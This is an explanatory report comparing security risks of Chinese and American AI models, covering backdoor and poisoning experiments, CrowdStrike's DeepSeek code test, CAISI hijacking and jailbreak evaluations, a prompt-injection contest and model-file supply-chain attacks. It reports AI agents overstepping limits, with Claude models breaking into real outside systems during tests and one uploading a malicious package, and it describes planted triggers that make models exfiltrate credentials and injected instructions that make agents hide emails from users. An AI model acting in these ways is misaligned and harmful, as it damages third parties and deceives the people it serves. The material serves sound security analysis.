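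The usual quality tests did not reveal the attack. Across 18 benchmarks, the larger model's average score stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original's, although the smaller model's fell by about six points. Tests of truthfulness, bias and safety did not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones with the same fine-tuning. In 161 further runs, the backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and usually worked with about 1,000 or more, regardless of their share of the training data. Pallakonda and colleagues tested one family of small models, one trigger and one harmful command. They also found ways to catch the attack, because it does no damage until an upload takes place.

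### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The researchers in these experiments knew about the backdoor from the start, whereas CrowdStrike tested a major published model without knowing whether it contained one. Its staff wrote 50 coding tasks and 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. One version described the model only as an assistant that writes code, and others added a customer or place, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and had another language model score the security of each answer.

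In CrowdStrike's test, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when given neutral instructions. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reports a rate of 16 per cent for one of the Western open-weight models in the same test. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike also found that its code was significantly less secure when the instructions mentioned Falun Gong or the Uyghurs.

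CrowdStrike summed this up as an increase of "up to 50%", which is easy to misread as meaning that half of the code was vulnerable. The figure is relative to the starting rate. When the prompt mentioned Tibet, the rate of flawed answers rose by 8.2 percentage points from 19 per cent, a relative increase of 43 per cent. That is about one more flawed answer for every twelve answers, and almost three-quarters of the answers still passed.

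Each version of the instructions produced only 250 answers, from fifty tasks sent five times each, so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed answers, against about 48 for the neutral version. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3 of every 100 comparisons, so one would expect three or four such gaps among the 120 altered versions even if the wording had no effect. The clustering of bad results around topics that Beijing considers sensitive is better evidence than the Tibet figure, because chance does not easily explain it.

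Small changes of wording can also affect code security for reasons unrelated to politics. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that typos and paraphrases alone have this effect in several open-weight models. The scoring is another possible source of error. CrowdStrike compared its automated judge with a human on 85 answers and found it 91 per cent accurate at spotting vulnerable code. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, but the judge could have created a false one if it was more likely to label code vulnerable when the code mentioned Tibet.

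CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish a cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Its preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one area changes its behaviour in others. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's positions, and the model may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and so written worse code when those words appeared.

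The size of the effect supports this reading. SilentCall's trigger worked almost every time, while an attacker relying on the word "Tibet" would get one extra flawed answer in twelve and could not control where the flaw was. Many of the flaws CrowdStrike describes are common ones, such as passwords written into the code, which any criminal could find and use. The evidence fits a side effect of political training at least as well as a deliberate backdoor, although an intelligence service might accept a weak effect because it is easy to deny. By CrowdStrike's own account, DeepSeek-R1 does not meet the definition of a backdoor.

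*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result. gersonkroiz tested two of the political triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference. This is weak evidence against the result, because an eight-point gap would be hard to detect with 100 answers for each version, and the automated judge rated 85 per cent of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz also pointed out that CrowdStrike had not published many details of its design.

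### Tests of later models

No one appears to have repeated CrowdStrike's full test on newer models. The nearest equivalent is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the research Cotton cited to the Commerce Department. Booz Allen, a large defence contractor that has invested in tools for analysing such models, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. The team measured how much each model's vulnerability score changed when the instructions said the code was for an American government agency.

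| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −18% |

These changes are also relative. The results vary too much among the Chinese models to be good evidence of a common policy. DeepSeek's newer model hardly reacted, although being American is a different cue from being in Tibet. Kimi K2.5 did not react at all. It is the base model of Cursor's Composer 2, the product that worried Cotton most.

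The samples are small here as well. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many tasks. If the scored runs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 trigger phrases, there would be fewer than eight for each combination of model and phrase. The consultant Lukasz Olejnik told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural and that the published evidence was not enough to support claims about Chinese models as a class. A Booz Allen representative said that the team had used the Chinese models online instead of downloading them, so the results may not carry over to self-hosted copies.

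*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) examines whether demographic details about the user affect code from two American models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 2.5. A scanner flagged 916 issues in 16,117 answers from the OpenAI model. Counts ranged from 34 to 71 across user types, but the study found no systematic pattern in either model. This suggests that user details do not always affect security in a consistent direction, though the study did not include the political triggers that CrowdStrike used.

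Booz Allen wrote that the models "did not generate backdoors" and that it had no proof that the flaws were intentional. It still recommended banning the models from government and critical infrastructure because they had not been shown to be trustworthy. That standard puts the burden of proof on developers, and few developers in any country could prove that their models contain no backdoor.

### The argument for restriction, premise by premise

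Supporters of a ban can accept that the tests have found nothing deliberate, because their argument concerns what a developer could hide. It has five premises:

1. The developer is subject to Chinese law and could not refuse an order from the state.
2. It could plant a backdoor in a model before publishing it.
3. The backdoor would survive a firm's fine-tuning.
4. Someone could trigger it inside a self-hosted system.
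5. It would then do serious harm.

The legal premise is the most clearly documented. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". A cybersecurity law of the same year requires cooperation with the security services, and later rules on algorithms and generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the Communist Party. Engineers who train a model in China are subject to these laws even if the model is hosted in the United States.

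The best objection is that the legal power to order a backdoor is not evidence that anyone has ordered one or is likely to. A backdoor in public weights is riskier to order than a secret transfer of user data, because everyone who downloaded the weights, including foreign intelligence agencies, would have a permanent copy of the evidence, and exposure could drive foreign users away from all Chinese models.

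A developer could almost certainly plant a backdoor in a model's weights. Pallakonda and colleagues planted one with ordinary fine-tuning, and a model's original developer has more control than they did because it chooses the training data and runs the tests before release. Making a backdoor that is both useful and unnoticed is harder, because the developer would have to choose the trigger and the harmful action in advance, without knowing which firms would use the model or what they would connect it to.

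Planting a backdoor can also damage the model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put one into a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and the share of test problems it solved fell from 33.7 to 6.7 per cent, a drop that a customer would notice. A developer with a large budget could probably avoid such a loss by adding the backdoor during the original training, but nobody has publicly shown this in a model as large as those that American firms now use.

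Zhan and colleagues mainly studied whether a backdoor survives when a firm adapts the model. Their example of this process was Cursor's Composer 2, which went through further general training, a short round of fine-tuning and then extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever works. The researchers planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that made them send a file of credentials to an outside server when they encountered a certain comment in a code file. They then gave each model clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measured how often the trigger still worked.

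| Model size | Version of the backdoor | Before adaptation | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| 3 billion | Hardened | – | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Hardened | – | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Hardened | – | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not reduce what was left. The researchers had given the hardened version extra training before release to help the backdoor withstand later changes. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider difference between the two types. Over several rounds of fine-tuning, ordinary backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effect, while a hardened one kept more than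 99 per cent.

These results suggest that a backdoor does not always survive further training. The hardened version in Zhan's experiment also required the attacker to know what kind of work the firm would use the model for and which agent software it would run. The experiment did not include further general training like Cursor's, which might weaken a backdoor more. But a backdoor with a low success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. At 7 per cent a try, 20 independent attempts have a 77 per cent chance of at least one success. Many firms also run a downloaded model unchanged, without any further training that could weaken a backdoor.

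Self-hosting stops the developer from contacting the model, but a backdoor's trigger can still arrive in the model's ordinary input. SilentCall's trigger was the date, which every system supplies automatically. A coding agent reads files that strangers wrote. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that the licence notice at the top of a file could reveal which company or agency owned the code and so trigger the backdoor. Airbnb's support assistant answers members of the public, any of whom could type a trigger phrase.

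Attackers will find it harder to benefit from a backdoor than to deliver its trigger. Matsuoka notes that a model on a machine cut off from the network has no way to "phone home", whatever its weights contain. If the trigger is a date, the attacker does not need to deliver it, but it would activate every copy of the model at about the same time, and so many simultaneous failures could soon expose the backdoor. If the trigger is a phrase, the attacker can target one victim but must find a way to get the phrase to that victim's model. The danger is therefore greatest for agents that read outside material and can also send data out.

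An agent with a backdoor could destroy a company's records if it had passwords and access to backups. Isolating a model offers protection, but not against vulnerabilities it plants in code, because programmers copy the code out of the isolated system and install it elsewhere. Such a vulnerability could remain in a finished product for years after the firm stopped using the model.

The objection to this last premise is that an attacker often doesn't need a backdoor. An attacker who can put a trigger in front of an agent can usually put malicious instructions there too, and such agent hijacking works on models with no backdoor. Matsuoka likewise argues that clean models can do substantial harm when a firm gives them too many permissions. A backdoor would help an attacker most against a firm that already defends itself well against hijacking, since SilentCall's upload needed no suspicious instructions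 that a filter could catch.

For a given firm, the premises combine by multiplication:

expected harm = P(planted) × P(survives) × P(triggered) × loss

The laboratory experiments help to estimate the probabilities that a backdoor survives and that it is triggered, and a firm can judge its own possible loss. Neither establishes the probability that a developer has planted a backdoor. Much of the disagreement over a ban comes from different estimates of that probability. Someone who puts it at 1 in 20 will estimate 50 times as much harm as someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000, even if they agree about everything else.

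### The search for a confirmed case

There are suspicions of deliberate backdoors in major published models, but no one has publicly confirmed one. CrowdStrike found behavior that was plausibly a side effect of political training, and Booz Allen found uneven code quality. Heim considered Booz Allen's study credible and accepted that Chinese developers could build in triggers, but thought it "pretty implausible" that they had deliberately built in the ones in the study. Matsuoka reviewed research and incident reports up to 5 August 2026 and found that each part of an attack had appeared somewhere, mostly in laboratories, but that no public report described a complete attack, from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction.

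A clean test result is more reassuring if the test was likely to find a backdoor. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has one. If the tests would detect a real backdoor 30 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate only to 1.4 per cent. If they would detect it 90 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to 0.2 per cent. The lower detection rate is probably more realistic, because most published tests never look for an unknown trigger. Better detection methods would reduce the uncertainty more than running more tests of the current kind.

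### Poisoned public data and domestic models

Someone other than the developer can plant a backdoor. Anthropic notes that anyone can post text online that may end up in a model's training data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text that developers take from Wikipedia. American developers also train on the public web, so a stranger could poison the models that a firm would adopt after a ban.

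Closed models can have backdoors too. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service on a mix of clean and poisoned examples, and again the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor worked. A firm that fine-tunes a closed model on contaminated data could therefore unknowingly plant a backdoor in its own system.

An outsider who poisons web pages has to guess which pages a developer will collect, and the poisoned text then has to survive filtering and months of later training. The developer faces none of these obstacles, so it can plant a backdoor more easily. If Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to plant backdoors deliberately, a ban reduces that risk, but it leaves the risk from poisoned web pages about the same.

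Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage against poisoning, because the attacker must act first and the developer can then inspect both the training data and the finished model. A firm that downloads the weights usually cannot inspect the data. Customers of a closed model can inspect neither the data nor the weights, so they must rely on the developer to have inspected them.

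## Measured security weaknesses of foreign and domestic models

Language models sometimes obey instructions they ought to ignore, even when nobody has planted a backdoor in them. Testers can measure that weakness without guessing at a developer's intentions, and they can run the same test on American and Chinese models. The main official results come from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. (NIST's website now also calls it CAISSI.)

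CAISI tests models for two weaknesses, agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, a third party plants instructions in material the model reads while working for a user. In jailbreaking, the user tries to get an answer the model should refuse to give.

### How the tests work

An agent receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or file it opens as one continuous text. Attackers exploit the fact that nothing in this text reliably separates instructions from information, as CAISI explained in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. For example, an employee might ask an agent to list the day's meetings, and one calendar entry might contain an instruction to email all attendees a link to "meeting notes" that leads to an attacker's website. If the agent sends the link, the attacker has hijacked it.

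CAISI's own hijacking test, HijackEval, puts the agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI gives the agent an ordinary task and hides an attack in the material the agent will read while doing it. CAISI then checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, in part or in full. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the attack worked. CAISI keeps the test private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass it.

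CAISI's staff collected some of the attacks from public sources online. For each model, they try 31 of these on practice scenarios, pick the most effective, and measure its success on new scenarios. This imitates a criminal who tries known tricks and keeps the best one. Other attacks are adaptive, meaning that a program writes candidate attacks against one particular model, tests them, and searches for stronger ones.

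Adaptive attacks, which are written for a particular model, can succeed far more often than existing ones. In its January 2025 experiment, CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted hijacking. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging systems they were not designed for. A low score against public attacks may therefore mean only that the developer has defended the model against known attacks.

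Repeated attempts also help attackers. When CAISI tried each of five attacker tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent for a single attempt to 80 per cent. It rose no further because some tasks rarely worked however often CAISI tried them. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100 per cent. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, so a firm needs to know which ones succeed as well as how many.

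CAISI's jailbreak test for hacking is simpler and uses 30 requests with a clearly malicious purpose. The testers send each request on its own, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. They measure how often the model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then produce something useless. A similar test covers sensitive biology questions but doesn't check whether the answers are correct.

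### CAISI's results for Chinese models

CAISI published its first comparison in September 2025, covering three DeepSeek models. Agents using even the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8 per cent. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, as TechRepublic noted in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results apply to self-hosted copies.

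NIST's announcement gave the hijacking figure as a ratio, without the two underlying rates. A twelvefold ratio could mean that DeepSeek's agents followed planted instructions 12 per cent of the time and the American agents 1 per cent, or that the rates were 60 and 5 per cent. A firm deciding whether to let an agent send email would treat those two cases very differently.

There is some reason to doubt CAISI's neutrality. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI and would write many of the possible restrictions, said the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But some of CAISI's later findings favoured Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that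 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did well in hijacking tests. These findings make slanted measurements less likely, though CAISI still decides which models to compare and which tests to publish.

CAISI's next two evaluations contained no hijacking or jailbreak results. The first, from December 2025, covered the abilities and censorship of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party talking points CAISI tested in Chinese, and with 7 per cent in English. The second, from May 2026, covered the ability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

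CAISI assessed security again in July 2026, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. None of the public attacks in the test hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 withstood adaptive attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI judged it "probably" more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models.

The word "probably" is appropriate because CAISI's adaptive test used only one attacker task and one hiding place, and repeated the search five times. The public attacks covered four tasks and three hiding places, but Zhipu could have found them online and trained its model to resist them. The adaptive test is therefore the better guide to how GLM-5.2 would fare against a determined attacker, and the American closed models did better in that test.

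Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had uneven safeguards against misuse. It refused most of the malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws, in ten tasks of up to 300 messages each. CAISI attributes this to safeguards that depend on whether a request sounds malicious. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models, but it answered many more than the American models did, and in greater detail.

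Later official tests focused on what attackers could do with a model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking tasks. The two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how they had to host the model, and they published no hijacking result. A firm considering running Kimi K3 as an agent therefore has no official figure for hijacking, the weakness most likely to affect it.

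Zhipu held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities on 17 September. Later that month, Fasano and colleagues reported that simple techniques had bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but had failed against Anthropic's own models with their normal safeguards on. Anthropic knows its defences well, so a comparison by an outside tester would be more convincing. Anthropic and CAISI used different attacks, so their results don't show that GLM-5.3 is easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2.

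### Which American models CAISI compared

For a firm that has to give up a self-hosted Chinese model, the closest replacement would be an American open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI's published evaluations contain almost no security results for these American models.

| Model evaluated | Published | Hijacking results | Jailbreak results | American open-weight model compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
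| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | gpt-oss, with no separate security result announced |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | No | No | gpt-oss, on ability only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | None named in the security tests |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No | No | None named |

All the American models that CAISI names in its security comparisons came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both put a great deal of work into security. CAISI's figures do not cover the models that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI publish or sell, which a firm might also choose.

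In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used the American closed models through their developers' services with the usual filters on, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters. This setup fairly represents what a firm gets if it signs up for a closed American model or downloads a Chinese one and does nothing more. It doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the filters.

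### A public contest with thirteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider comparison. It analyses a hijacking contest that the security company Gray Swan held with support from UK AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes, and 8,648 of their roughly 272,000 attempts on 13 models succeeded. The models included several American closed ones, Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and one American open-weight model, Meta's SecAlign-70B.

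In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the assistant complies, the user sees no sign that anything was omitted and misses the deadline.

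Participants hijacked every model at least once. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American model. Every Chinese model had a lower rate than Gemini. This does not contradict CAISI's finding about DeepSeek, because CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with any Google model.

At those rates, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 5 per cent chance of hijacking Opus 4.5 at least once and about a 59 per cent chance of hijacking Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once.

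The contest made attacks easier than usual. Attackers could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. They chose which models to attack, though they saw only anonymous labels, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which makes the ranking less exact.

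CAISI reported in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks which worked on the more secure models tended to work on weaker ones, but seldom the other way round. The competition's organisers published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen and failed against every closed model. They selected those attacks for release, so the number does not measure how much weaker Qwen was. These attacks are relevant to Airbnb's customised Qwen models, although the competition used a different version of Qwen.

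### How well country of origin predicts security

In the contest, hijacking rates for American models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, and every Chinese model fell within that range. A ban on Chinese models at the time would have meant that firms lost access to Kimi K2 and Qwen but kept Gemini 2.5 Pro. Capability did not reliably predict hijacking rates either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the more capable models in the contest.

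Chinese models also differ from one another, so knowing that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models are both Chinese would not help a firm choose between them. The best Chinese models have changed quickly. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came just over nine months after its report on DeepSeek, though the two reports do not measure improvement in one product because the models came from different companies. DeepSeek's own safeguards do not seem to have improved much. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro through the developer's own service for its *Security Stress Test*. Three fairly simple kinds of attack got past the safeguards 98 to 100 per cent of the time, and the jailbroken model remained almost as useful as before.

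A supporter of a ban could answer that laws have to use rough categories. In both of CAISI's published hijacking comparisons, the American models as a group beat the Chinese ones, and a lawmaker may prefer a rule that is right on average to one that requires testing every model. This argument is reasonable if firms would otherwise choose badly and would replace Qwen or GLM with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the kind of replacement CAISI has tested.

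The argument is much weaker for firms that would switch to an American open-weight model, because in CAISI's comparisons the American models with known results were closed and the Chinese ones were open. Separating the effect of nationality from that of closed hosting would require testing gpt-oss and other American open-weight models on the same hijacking test as GLM-5.2, with the same filters or none. SecAlign-70B's result would be weak evidence about ordinary American open-weight models, because Meta trained it specifically to resist hijacking.

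Test results also go out of date. A company that sells access to a closed model can strengthen its defences for all its customers at once, but security improvements in newer open-weight models, such as Zhipu's, don't protect a company still running last year's DeepSeek or gpt-oss.

### What matters to the firm running the model

Hijacking is a greater risk to most firms than jailbreaking. A hijacked agent harms the firm that runs it, by leaking customers' data or changing the firm's code, and the attacker only has to get the agent to read a message. A jailbreak usually gives the attacker information. If a travel company uses GLM-5.2 to summarise support calls, whether the model will answer questions about dangerous biology makes very little difference to the company's security.

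Jailbreak resistance matters more when the public can send prompts to the model. A customer-service assistant that explains how to write malware could embarrass its owner or lead to a lawsuit. The risk is greater if the assistant can also look up bookings or issue refunds, because a user who jailbreaks it might gain access to another customer's account. Strict safeguards can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused to help it investigate an intrusion.

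Closed services come with filters that a self-hosting firm has to build for itself. The firm can screen incoming text for planted instructions, check each action before the agent carries it out, or require a person to approve anything that sends data outside. CAISI's results for Chinese models therefore apply to a firm that has added no protection. A company with a good security team may do much better, but a start-up that deploys a model in a hurry may well match CAISI's set-up exactly. A firm that self-hosts an American model has to build the same protections.

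Filters do not solve the problem. Dziemian and colleagues note that human and automated attackers who adapt their methods keep getting past the defences researchers propose. Limits on what an agent may do are more dependable, because an agent that cannot send email cannot leak a file by email, even if an attacker has fooled it. These limits work equally well with models from any country.

A published score is only a starting point. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises firms to test the exact model and set-up they intend to use, and notes that the DeepSeek results apply only to the versions CAISI tested. For example, Cursor's further training of Composer 2 could have made it easier or harder to hijack than its base model. DoorDash uses many Chinese models, so it would have many to test.

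### Models that broke into real systems during tests

An agent can also do damage when nobody has tricked it. In October 2026, the security research company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in the company's tests (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate simulations, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

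The most serious known cases of 2026 involved American models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

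OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems in July. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describe similar incidents.

These incidents are poor evidence of how often a model would attack someone in ordinary use. They happened during tests of hacking ability, and Anthropic's models had been told that the targets were not real. A model that summarises support calls is not asked to hack anything. The more relevant finding for an ordinary firm is that the Claude models carried on despite signs that they had been misinformed. A coding agent that has been told it is working on a test copy of a database could make the same mistake with the real one. The firm would then depend on its access controls, and in Anthropic's case a configuration error had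 broken the models' isolation.

The incidents also don't prove that American models are more reckless than Chinese ones. The public knows about them because the companies disclosed or confirmed them, so a developer that tested less or kept its results quiet would appear safer. The incidents are still a reason not to assume that an American model is safe, since a firm that gave up a Chinese model might well buy its replacement from one of these companies.

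The replacement might also do more harm if it went wrong. In UK AISI and CAISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. The institutes tested the American models without the filters that customers normally get. Still, a firm that replaced Kimi K3 with one of those models could have an agent that is harder for outsiders to hijack but better at breaking into systems if its own instructions or controls are faulty.

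## Tampered files, unsafe loaders and unofficial copies

Even if a developer publishes a sound model, a firm may end up running an altered copy. The model usually passes through a public repository, often through a compression program run by a stranger, and finally through the software that loads it. An attacker who interferes at any of these points may be able to take over the firm's machine without changing how the model behaves.

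### File formats

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all the space. The folder also contains a configuration file that describes the model's structure and, in some cases, Python programs.

The safety of opening a weights file depends on its format. The older format, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding an object in the computer's memory, and the loading software carries them out. These instructions can include almost any command, so a pickle file can install malware while it loads, before the model runs. Hugging Face released a safer format, SafeTensors, in September 2022. As *PickleBall* (2025) explains, a SafeTensors file encodes only the values of the weights, so the loader has nothing to execute. GGUF, the usual format for compressed language models, dates from August 2023 and also stores data instead of a program. Safe formats do not protect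 against a backdoor in the weights themselves, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

### Malicious uploads and abandoned names

Anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload a model that imitates someone else's. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which posed as a tool that OpenAI had released. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the page copied OpenAI's text almost word for word but added instructions to run an extra file. On Windows, that file silently downloaded a program that stole passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

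The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours before Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated the count. Of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository, 657 had names that fitted one of two patterns typical of automatically generated names. The number of real victims is unknown.

Repositories scan uploads to catch such files. Hugging Face's partner Protect AI had run about four million scans by April 2025 and found roughly 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). Many of these are probably harmless, and scanners also miss real attacks. ReversingLabs, another security company, reports that Hugging Face's pickle scanner checks files against a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can use one that isn't listed. The scanner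 also failed to read deliberately broken files properly.

Warnings about unsafe models help only if developers act on them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged and found 3,757 of them named in at least one public code project on GitHub. The most frequently referenced model was a test model made by Hugging Face itself, so a flag does not prove malice. The paper also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 code files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Companies may check this before a model reaches their code, which this method would not detect.

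An attacker can also take over a name that developers already trust. Programs usually fetch a model by its name and its publisher's account name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that when a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name again. The two researchers, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, took over abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues still listed. They uploaded models containing a hidden program and gained access to the cloud machines that ran them. Thousands of open-source projects had the same weakness. Google began daily checks for orphaned models after the researchers reported the problem in February 2025.

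The standard protection is to "pin" a model, which means requesting one exact version by its identifier instead of whatever is currently published under the model's name. A firm can also keep its own copy of a version it has checked.

An intruder in a model repository's systems could in principle tamper with many models at once. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that made the company's processing software run code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the intruders gained write access to the company's source code, but that its staff found no unauthorised changes and the published software packages matched their expected hashes. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. Both findings come from the company's own investigation.

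### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one byte produces a different hash, and there is no practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If a firm's copy has the same hash as the developer's original, the two files are identical. But the firm needs a trustworthy source for the expected hash, because an attacker who controls the download page can post the hash of a tampered file.

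Digital signatures address that problem. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a developer lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature without knowing the key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a standard for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) present in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

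A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved these exact files, but not that the files are safe. Google (2025) states that the method assumes nobody has compromised the systems on which the developer trained the model. A developer that had planted a backdoor could still sign the model.

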